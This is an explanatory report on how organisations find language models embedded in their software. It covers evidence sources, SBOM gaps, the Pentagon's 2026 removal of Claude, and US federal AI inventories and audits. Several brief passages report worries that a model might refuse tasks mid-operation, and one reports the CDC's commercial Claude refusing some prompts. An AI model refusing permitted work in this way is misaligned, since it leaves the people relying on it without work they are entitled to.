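# Inventorying where language models sit inside large software systems

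## What counts as an embedded language model, and the traces it leaves

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text. Most people know the kind they can chat with. Organisations also build language models into other software, where they sort, summarise or rewrite text between steps without users chatting with them. Security teams, auditors and regulators want to know where these embedded models are.

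Suppose a customer emails an electricity company to complain about a bill. The company's mail system uses a language model to classify the message as a complaint, and forwards it to the help desk. The help-desk software uses another to detect that the message is in Portuguese and its writer is angry, and moves it up the queue. A third model summarizes the customer's eleven earlier messages in four lines. A clerk who opens the ticket and reads those lines might well tell an auditor that the company uses no AI.

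Features like these are common. In February 2025, the help-desk software company Zendesk began turning on detection of a message's intent, language and sentiment, suggested answers, and a writing aid by default for new buyers of its Advanced AI add-on (Zendesk, 2025). Someone at each of those customers knowingly bought an AI add-on, but the complaints manager may not know about it two years later.

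Each model in the electricity company's chain is an embedded model component, meaning a language model that does one job inside a larger program and that the program's maker does not present to the user as an AI product. This definition excludes chat assistants and sentiment detectors built on older statistical methods, though a clerk could not tell such a detector from one built on a language model. Researchers who study source code tend to use a broader definition. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of poor coding practices, includes any system that uses a language model as a component, from a single request to elaborate agents, and examines 692 open-source examples.

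US federal purchasing rules use a narrower definition. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), from the White House budget office, covers AI built into another system but exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency has to consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from its AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar would probably be exempt, unless people use it mainly for its AI. The exemption spares purchasing staff a great deal of paperwork, but it also leaves out much of the software in which embedded models are easiest to overlook.

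A model inventory is a maintained list of the models an organisation runs or relies on, recording each one's place, purpose, owner and supplier. A register is a published inventory, usually of AI in government. Most US federal agencies must publish one and update it at least yearly, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. Practitioners disagree about how much an inventory should hold. In TechTarget's *How AI leaders can build an AI feature inventory*, Richa Taldar, a product manager at Walmart, wants the record to include costs, renewal dates, known risks and measured outcomes. Allan Dabre of the accounting firm PwC would keep only five essentials because, he says, nobody maintains a fifteen-field template past the second month.

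Coverage is the share of the models actually in use that an inventory or a search method finds. If a company uses sixty models and its inventory lists forty, ten of which have since been retired, the inventory's coverage is thirty out of sixty, or one half. The length of the list doesn't indicate its coverage. In practice the total number of models in use is unknown, because some may not have been found, so an auditor can only estimate coverage, for instance by running a second, independent search and seeing what it adds. Much of the literature skips this step. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reviewed proposed remedies for unapproved AI in critical infrastructure and found that they often assume the activity is already known or discoverable.

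### Three separate questions

An inventory entry needs to state whether a model is present, which model it is, and what it can read or change. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

Code can indicate that a program uses a language model without identifying the model. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched for open-source projects that use models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. It started with import statements, the lines with which a program loads a library, then looked for code that calls a model and traced the model's name back through the program. It excluded projects that imported a library but never called it, since an import alone does not show use. It also excluded projects where the name could not be worked out from the code, perhaps because the program reads it from a settings file when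 it starts. The second exclusion was reasonable for a study of licences, but an auditor can't make it, because such a program may well be running a model.

What data an embedded model can access depends more on the surrounding program than on the model. A summarizer that receives the text of one ticket can read only that ticket. The same program may reach every mailbox in the company if it has an access grant, a standing permission that lets one online service read or change data in another. The grant is usually an OAuth token, a digital pass that stands in for a password. Kovrr, a vendor with an interest in the matter, argues that embedded features inherit the parent application's permissions, and that switching a feature off often leaves those permissions as broad as before. If so, an inventory entry marked "disabled" shows that the feature is currently off, but not what data the application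 can still access.

### Where a model can sit

The simplest case is a program written in-house that calls a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers and answers requests over a network. Developers can see the supplier's client package in the program's package list and a key, the secret string that identifies the paying customer, in its configuration. Network staff can see connections to the supplier's address, and the finance department receives an invoice. Direct calls to a few big suppliers were common in the 149 Android apps whose open code *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examined by hand. Of these apps, 111 used OpenAI's models, 41 used Google's and four used a local model from an open-source vendor. The counts for all suppliers add up to 177, so some apps used more than one supplier, and a search that stopped at the first match in each app would have missed the others.

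The network address is weaker evidence than it looks. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network staff see an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery network that also serves unrelated sites, and cannot tell which program on the machine opened it.

This evidence weakens further when a program reaches the model through another service. Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock resell other companies' models under an address that belongs to the customer's own account, and the charge appears on the cloud bill. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models at one address. A model gateway is software that passes requests from many programs to one or more models, so the programs don't name the supplier. The code and network logs then identify only the gateway, but whoever runs it can look up where each request went. Package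 names can also mislead, because many of these services accept requests in OpenAI's format. A program that includes OpenAI's package may therefore be using another company's model, and Canale and Soulis note that one environment variable (a setting outside the code) is usually enough to change the route.

A feature inside purchased software leaves the buyer far fewer traces. The vendor's servers call the model, so the buyer's network staff see only the usual traffic to a known vendor, and if the subscription price includes the feature, finance sees no new invoice. The buyer must rely mostly on release notes, administrator settings and contract terms. The most useful source is often the vendor's list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf. Microsoft publishes such a list for its online services, including AI suppliers, and lets customers subscribe to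 changes. Legal and procurement staff are the most likely to read these lists. However, the lists name companies rather than models, and one feature may use several models. Microsoft's Researcher tool, for example, can draft a report with one model and pass it to another for a further round of reasoning.

An organisation's own machines may hold an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Using it sends no requests to a supplier and generates no usage bill, so a search of network logs or invoices will miss it unless the logs go back as far as the download. Its traces are the model file, which is usually very large, and the program that runs it, such as Ollama or LM Studio. The machine's administrator can find both.

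Language models can also enter a system without anyone choosing them, through transitive dependencies. A transitive dependency is a software package that a program includes only because another package needs it. For example, a team might add a library for reading PDFs, which brings in a second library for describing images, which brings in a package for calling a hosted model. That package's name will appear some levels down in the full dependency list. The package may never call a model, though, because it can't call a paid service without a key, and the team may never use the part of the library that tries to. Transitive dependencies are therefore where a package scan is most useful for detecting possible models, but also where it gives the weakest evidence that a model is in use.

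By shadow AI, most people mean an employee's own script or personal account, used at work without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for the organisation's technology. Shadow AI overlaps only partly with embedded components. Taldar's worry is about software that the organisation has already vetted and trusts. The organisation gets no invoice if the employee pays for the account, but connecting the account to a work mailbox creates an access grant that the mail administrator can list.

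Scripts are harder to find. Canale and Soulis studied agents, programs in which a model decides on actions and tools carry them out on the user's machine. They sorted the evidence on a Windows laptop into six layers: the software's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration and history. Commercial desktop agents show up in nearly all of them. A home-made script of a few dozen lines has no installer or product name, so it shows up only while it runs, in its connections and perhaps in its configuration. Its processes alone are weak evidence that it uses a model, because the same script would behave identically if it called an ordinary web service. Only the identity of the service distinguishes the two cases. If the service is behind a shared delivery network, the laptop's record of recently looked-up names links the connection to a model supplier for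 one to five minutes. Whoever manages the laptops can therefore see the script if they check at the right moment.

### Why this is harder than listing ordinary software

Organisations have long kept lists of their software. The most developed form is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with agencies from thirteen other countries. An SBOM that meets it should list every component, including transitive dependencies, so it ought to include the package among the PDF library's dependencies.

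CISA's guidance fits a hosted model badly. It defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another. By that wording, a hosted summarizer is a dependency of the help desk, which cannot summarize without it. But the explanation that follows refers to a component that *includes* another, and the help desk includes no part of the model, only a small package for sending requests and an address to send them to. Another field calls for a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the component's executable file. The customer of a hosted model has no such file and could at best enter "unknown". CISA does not forbid listing the model, and it counts AI systems and online services among possible components. It says that both may need additional elements, which it leaves to other documents. In one of those, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks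 for the models in a system and the external services that the system calls.

An inventory can also miss local models. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, and a file of trained parameters is arguably not code.

The omission matters because CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed. That inference is fair for installed packages if the list is complete, but it fails for hosted models, since a help desk can have an accurate SBOM that lists no model and still send every complaint to one.

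A model can also arrive after the software is installed, because a supplier can switch it on by changing a default. In January 2026 Microsoft enabled Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The models were off by default for customers in the EU, the neighbouring EFTA countries and the UK, and unavailable in government clouds. Microsoft also offers customers in those European regions a setting under which Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint uses Anthropic's models by default. In July the company did something similar with models that OpenAI itself operates. According to the notice from Microsoft (2026), the setting appeared on 9 July, switched off, and would turn on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator chose "No users".

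Copilot is openly an AI product, so it isn't strictly an embedded component, and Microsoft announced both changes. But the mechanism is the same for less publicized features. Copilot already used OpenAI's models on computers that Microsoft runs, and in July GPT-5.6 became available both that way and directly from OpenAI. Berry (2026), of the research firm Directions on Microsoft, concludes that OpenAI's own infrastructure can now handle Copilot requests. An inventory with "GPT-5.6" in the model column would have been right before and after 24 July, even though the company that processed the data might have changed.

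Suppliers can also replace the model without changing the interface. Programs often request a model by an alias, a general name that the supplier can switch from one dated version to another. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists other things that users do not control: a router may send different requests to different models, safety filters change, and suppliers retire versions. None of this changes the customer's code, so it does not prompt a new SBOM, which CISA ties to new versions of the software.

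A contract can close part of the gap. OMB tells federal agencies to consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features or components to a system under contract. That requirement would cover adding a new summarizer, but it may not cover replacing the model behind an existing one, which a vendor could reasonably regard as maintenance.

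## The Pentagon's search for Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to remove one AI supplier's models from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, which meant finding them first. Unlike most auditors, the department could set deadlines for its suppliers, threaten their contracts and demand answers that carried criminal liability if false, so pressure alone probably can't close any gaps that remained in the search.

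US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The government also bought contractors' products that contained Claude or were built with its help.

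Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its officials said that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions and that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

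### The order on its way down

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to do so. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Taken literally, this would have forced a company with one Pentagon contract to stop using Claude for its civilian customers as well. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. The Defense Department's six months would have ended on 27 August.

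Civilian agencies, some of which list their uses of Claude in public registers, acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week, and leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. These measures stop employees from opening Claude themselves but do little about purchased products whose vendors call Claude from their own servers. Someone at the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have recognized this problem, because on 2 March the department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

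The Pentagon's own instructions came later, in a memo dated 6 March (5 March in the court's account) and signed by its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. The memo gave the armed forces 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using the products on defence work. CBS News, which obtained the memo, reported that it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

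On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the supply-chain designation. A second designation, under a different law, stayed in force, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Between those two decisions, on 2 April, Davies reissued the memo. Breaking Defense found the two versions almost identical, except that the new one no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. This was probably because of the San Francisco injunction. The judge had left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers in the ordinary way, so an order to remove the software was less open to legal challenge if it did not rest on the suspended finding. The 180 days started again, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

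In April the defence manufacturer General Atomics wrote to its suppliers about the memo. *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) still used the wording of the March version, describing Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk. It mentioned the 180-day period without a starting date, so a supplier who had only this letter could not have worked out when the period ended. The company told suppliers to review the memo and their orders, take "appropriate measures, as needed" and answer quickly if it asked about compliance, but it did not explain how to look for Claude.

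The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which funds and manages much of the service's research, sent its contractors a notice seven weeks later, on 9 July. The laboratory wanted them to find all use of Anthropic in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. The removal date was four weeks before the department's deadline, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

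By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor who first heard of the order that day had 23 days to complete the search, although the laboratory had evidently told some contractors earlier. That might be plenty for a company that already kept a model inventory, but others first had to work out which of their suppliers to ask.

### What contractors had to answer

Contractors reported through a publicly accessible online form hosted by Microsoft. Many also received separate letters and questionnaires from contracting offices or from the larger companies they supplied. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's July advice to contractors, describes requests that differed in scope, deadline and wording, even between offices of the same agency.

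Some letters had two boxes, one for contractors that used Anthropic's products in the contract and one for those that did not. The lawyers thought the wording of at least one letter was ambiguous enough that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Other letters were long questionnaires. A typical one covered the contractor's own use of Claude, whether Anthropic's technology powered anything it delivered, whether any subcontractor or lower-tier supplier used it, whether the contractor planned to adopt it later, and how fast it could remove what it found. Many ended with a certificate of accuracy that cited the federal law against false statements.

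The larger companies, known as prime contractors, often wrote their own versions. One form gave a subcontractor two options. It could certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its suppliers had confirmed there were no Anthropic products, or it could declare the products it had found and commit to removing them all by a fixed date. Neither option fits a firm that is still waiting for its software vendors to reply.

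The law behind the designation still in force was less strict than that form. Where a contract contains the relevant clause, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", report any covered use within three business days of identifying it, and plan how to limit the risk. In an earlier note from March, Mayer Brown (2026) said contractors had ten business days to report the mitigation plan and could request waivers for individual programmes. Exemptions inside the Pentagon were narrower: only Davies could grant one, for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit asking had to submit a full plan for managing the risk.

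Contractors also had to decide what counted as use. According to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers said in court that the designation in the San Francisco case would apply only to work in which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. It would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If a company's engineers had written part of a radar program with Claude's help, that designation would not have applied to them on the Justice Department's reading, but they would apparently have had to report the use under the research laboratory's July notice. Trade associations told the district court that their members had no clear guidance for cases where Anthropic-assisted work was embedded in what they sold.

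These differences matter because the Pentagon cannot compile an inventory by adding up the replies if one contractor reports every use of Claude and another reports only software in which Claude runs as a component. Mayer Brown advised clients to specify which contracts and systems they had reviewed and to certify only what they had verified. The advice was for avoiding liability, but replies that followed it would also have given the Pentagon better information than a bare "no", because they would have shown which contracts and systems had not been reviewed.

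Even a careful contractor might not know whether it uses Claude. For example, a small firm might test engine parts for the Air Force and draft its reports with a purchased writing tool. The tool's maker rents models from a cloud platform that offers Claude and several others, and its software picks a model for each request based on price and length. The testing firm has no account with Anthropic and gets no invoices from it, so to answer the questionnaire it has to ask the toolmaker, which may reply that only some requests go to Claude. National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) warned contractors about this kind of arrangement and suggested asking vendors whether customers could disable Claude or switch to another supported model.

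A contractor with an ordinary commercial subscription to Microsoft's Copilot could also have received Claude when the default changed in January. That change did not apply to the government clouds, where the contractor might keep its military work.

The Pentagon could not tell from the forms alone what share of the systems using Claude its search had found. It would have needed to compare them with a second source, such as the cloud platforms' records of which customers had called Claude, or a trial in which it switched off access and watched what failed. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's systems off Claude if it preferred another supplier. That help could have covered the systems Anthropic knew about, but it would have been less useful for a writing tool that a contractor had bought.

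### Maven

The best-known product containing Claude was Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir builds for the military. Maven gathers data from many sources, picks out points of military interest and speeds up intelligence analysis and targeting. A person familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and identify patterns.

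Maven only partly fits the definition of an embedded component. Its users know that it is an AI system, and some evidently know which model they are using. But they work with Palantir's product, in which Claude does certain jobs, and the Pentagon's Maven contracts are with Palantir. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain places. She compared it to a chatbot and said it was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

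Finding the model was easy because Palantir knew whose it was. Removing it was harder, although a source close to Palantir described swapping one model for another as simple. In early March, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's "Claude code" (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. A prompt is a written instruction to the model, and people usually refine it by trying it on the model they have. A different model given the same prompt may leave out a detail or arrange the answer in a way the next step can't process, so someone has to test each workflow again. A replacement model also has to pass security reviews before it can enter a classified network.

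The phrase "Claude code" is ambiguous, because Anthropic also sells a programming tool called Claude Code. If the sources meant the tool, Claude helped write part of Maven's software, and that code may remain whichever model Maven now calls. A search for connections to Claude would not find it. Deciding whether it should count is the same problem the radar engineers faced.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved to other suppliers. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) takes the figure to refer to the military's classified systems. Michael also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much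 faster than either. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) notes that Sankar spoke as a contractor to the US military.

Both men were in a position to know about Maven, and both had reasons to report a smooth transition. Their statements could be accurate even if the Pentagon were still using Claude in many places. Michael did not explain what the 90% was a percentage of. Suppose Claude ran in ten classified systems and Maven accounted for four-fifths of the requests. Moving Maven alone would then be 10% of the job measured by systems and 80% measured by requests. Palantir might also have changed the model Maven normally calls but kept Claude as a fallback for workflows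 it had not yet rebuilt. An office with an exemption from Davies could go on using Claude, and an official might reasonably leave that office out of the total. Nothing public shows that any of these happened. Ruling them out would require Maven's configuration on every network where it runs and a log of the requests it sent.

The figure also covers classified networks, where Claude should have been easiest to find. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every Claude model before approving it for operational use, so there should be an approval record for each model on those networks. No comparable records exist for contractors' writing tools and cloud subscriptions, and Michael gave no percentage for them.

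These counts would also leave out the official who told Vincent about paying for Claude personally and doing in twenty minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether this was government work. Part of the official's complaint was that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, offered no way for other programs to call its models. That restriction annoys people who want to build agents, but it also keeps the platform's models out of other software, where someone would later have to look for them.

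### What Anthropic could see

A company that hosts a model can help find forgotten uses of it, because its records show at least which accounts send requests. Anthropic did not have even this information for Claude Gov on military systems. The district court treated it as undisputed that, after handing the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic could not view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a limited safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It had no direct view of how the military used the model and no technical means of enforcing the two limits at the centre of the dispute, which existed only in the contract.

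The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose partly from the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior administration official said that the military had used Claude in the raid, through Palantir, and that an Anthropic executive had then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. The official said the question seemed to imply disapproval. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters."

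The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, since the denial does not rule out a technical conversation in which the raid came up. In a later court declaration, Michael described the contact as an unnamed executive questioning the technology's use. The court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of using it, or something else. It also found it undisputed that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

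If the executive did ask, the question is what one would expect from a company that can't see its customer's requests. The episode alone would be weak evidence that the company can't see them, because people also ask questions they half know the answer to. The undisputed account of how the military ran Claude Gov is much better evidence. Whether or not the executive asked, an auditor should not assume that a model's developer can list the places where the model runs. When a customer uses the model through a partner's platform, the partner may know far more.

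On a podcast in March, Michael recalled wondering after the exchange what would have happened if the software had refused a request in the middle of such a raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he took the worry to Hegseth, and that the leadership then realised how much it depended on one supplier with no alternative. The department knew it used Claude, having signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million the previous July, but its leaders apparently didn't know which operations would stop without it. A model inventory that recorded each model's purpose would have helped, particularly if it had also named a substitute.

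A model can also come to notice when it refuses prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because they concerned dangerous diseases. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. The commercial version and Claude Gov had different safeguards and usage terms, so a reader could not have told from an inventory entry listing only "Claude" why one agency got refusals.

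### The two rulings

On 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months would have ended, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon's risk memo had relied on the danger that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin wrote that the government had since backed away from that argument and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, because it remained free to choose its suppliers.

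The courts considered the second designation separately. On 25 September, four days before the removal deadline, the appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow the two contested uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options, including review by the full court.

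The judges were partly concerned with different dangers. Lin's finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models addresses the fear that the company might switch Claude off. It does not fully address the fear that a model might refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, which requires no access. The Pentagon's tests before deployment are the main protection against such refusals, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why they would be insufficient. But these tests protect only the systems that someone knows contain a model.

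The second ruling did not cancel the first because they concerned different laws. Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic was no longer in force, but the ban on using its products in military contracts remained. A contractor that discovered Claude inside a purchased tool the week after the September ruling still had to report it within three business days if its contract contained the clause and the tool had been used in the work.

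## Government AI registers and the audits that tested them

The order to stop using Claude reached US civilian agencies about a month after the deadline for publishing their yearly lists of AI uses. Reporters could therefore compare what the agencies had listed with what they said they were removing. Auditors have been checking such lists for several years, but they seldom have a second source like this and mostly depend on what the agencies tell them.

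### How the federal inventory is made

President Trump first ordered federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI in December 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement two years later. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the instructions. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which covers the latest inventory, applies to every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community. An agency that uses no AI has to tell OMB so and post a notice on its website.

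Agencies inventory AI by "use case", which OMB defines as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. An entry describes a job, such as answering employees' questions about their benefits, and one job may involve several pieces of software. Agencies must include uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or retired since the previous year. The instructions explicitly cover AI embedded in other systems and AI that an outside company built or bought for the agency, and OMB tells agencies to lean towards inclusion when unsure. On paper, this rule is broader than OMB's purchasing memo, which exempts common commercial products with AI built in.

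AI in national security systems or intelligence work is exempt. So is basic and applied research, unless it aims at an application for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or has an agreement to move into operation. Agencies may also keep an entry out of the public version if, for example, freedom-of-information law would let them withhold it, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

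A separate rule, more important for embedded models, lets agencies report some common uses collectively. OMB lists twenty such uses, each of which need be reported only once, however many offices have it. They include sorting incoming email, prioritizing internal service or help-desk tickets, summarizing long reports, improving written messages, generating code and using AI tools in word processors. Much of the electricity company's chain of models would fit on that list if the company were a federal agency. OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance individually because so much commercial software now contains AI, but the law doesn't allow agencies to leave these uses out altogether. An agency must still report a use individually if it counts as "high-impact", a category for AI behind decisions with serious effects on people.

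Each entry has up to 32 fields, nine of which apply only to high-impact uses in full operation. The fields cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, whether it involves personal data and, for purchased systems, the vendor's name. There is no field for the model's name, but there is one for describing the data used to train or evaluate "the model(s)", which would be hard for agencies to fill in without knowing which models they were.

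OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). News reports differ on how fast it grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. Both can be right, because several agencies were late in 2024 and an updated list for that year, which FedScoop also reported, has 2,133 uses. The number of agencies also varies by source. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 for 2025, perhaps because it groups them differently.

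Neither percentage measures the growth of AI in government. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase over the updated 2024 list. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now listing research and development it had previously left out. The year before, NASA's total had fallen, which officials attributed to a clarified definition of research in the instructions.

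### Which agencies named Claude

In early March 2026 FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, read the 2025 disclosures of 20 agencies for its article *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Roughly half of the agencies mentioned at least one use of Claude or Anthropic's tools, and FedScoop judged this almost certainly an undercount.

Some entries were quite specific. NASA listed two chatbots and gave the model version for both, Sonnet 3.5. One was on trial at Goddard Space Flight Center for editing documents and explaining code. The other was planned for staff at Langley Research Center who handle sensitive but unclassified information. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had planned to automate analytical reports with Claude. The Office of Personnel Management listed summarizing, drafting and "decision support" as uses still in a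 test environment.

The Treasury's disclosure didn't mention Claude, but a Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding, most commonly Claude Code, and had moved easily to products from OpenAI and Google. The omission may not have broken any rule. Generating code is one of the twenty uses that agencies may report collectively, so a single line stating that Treasury staff write code with AI would probably have satisfied OMB. The department could give a figure within days of the order, but the inventory didn't require anyone to record it.

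The Department of Veterans Affairs gave more detail than the form required in its entry for a tool in its Cybersecurity Operations Center. It named the vendor, Andesite AI, and added that Andesite uses "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)" to help review and investigate possible security incidents. Readers can therefore trace the tool through Andesite and Amazon's cloud to Anthropic. If the department had named only the vendor, as the form asks, a search of the inventory for "Anthropic" or "Claude" would have missed the tool. The department might even have been able to report the tool collectively, because OMB's list of common uses includes managing security controls with AI.

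FedScoop gave several reasons to suspect an undercount. The inventories exclude the Defense Department, national security uses and most research. Agencies differ in how much detail they give, and some name neither the model nor its maker. Many agencies also reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir, and may list only that company. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, uses Palantir's software, and an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that officials would be removing Claude from the chatbot.

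The review searched for names in documents that did not have to contain them, so it gives a minimum number of agencies and little information about the number of uses. Treasury is the only agency the article identifies as having used Claude without mentioning it. That case is enough to show that the absence of a model's name is poor evidence that an agency doesn't use it, but not how common such omissions are. Finding that out would have required asking the same question of each of the roughly ten agencies that mentioned neither Claude nor Anthropic.

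### What US auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first checked whether agencies had filled in their inventories properly. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the federal requirements. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation, and three had reported none. Only five of the twenty gave complete information for every use they listed. The other fifteen had gaps or errors, such as not stating how far along a project was, and two had included things they later decided were not AI. The audit tested the entries more than coverage, so an agency that listed ten uses in full and left out another fifty could have been among the five.

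The next audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counted uses of generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models. Across the 11 agencies it covered, reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses rose from 32 to 282. The auditors read the names and summaries in the inventories, picked out every use that might be generative and asked the agencies to check the result. Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its figure is GAO's own reading. This method would easily miss a language model in an entry described only as "prioritizes service requests", unless someone at the agency corrected it.

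GAO again found duplicate entries and empty fields but considered the data reliable enough for a general overview. In 2023 it had recommended that nine of these agencies bring their inventories up to standard. In July 2025 it still considered all nine recommendations open.

An audit of the US Internal Revenue Service came closer to measuring coverage because the auditors also looked for AI missing from the agency's inventory. In June 2025 the inventory listed 126 active uses, up from 10 reported in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public could have seen fewer than half of them, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Sixty-two entries had at least one flaw. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status.

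The auditors also found that the inventory omitted AI used by ID.me, a contractor that verifies the identities of taxpayers who open online accounts, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that the agency's criminal investigators had bought to gather online information about suspects. After the audit began, the investigators planned to submit seven more uses. Officials responsible for missing entries said they knew about the agency's AI rules but not that the rules covered AI supplied under contract. The investigators added that OMB's 2024 instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and that listing theirs might have revealed information to people outside law enforcement.

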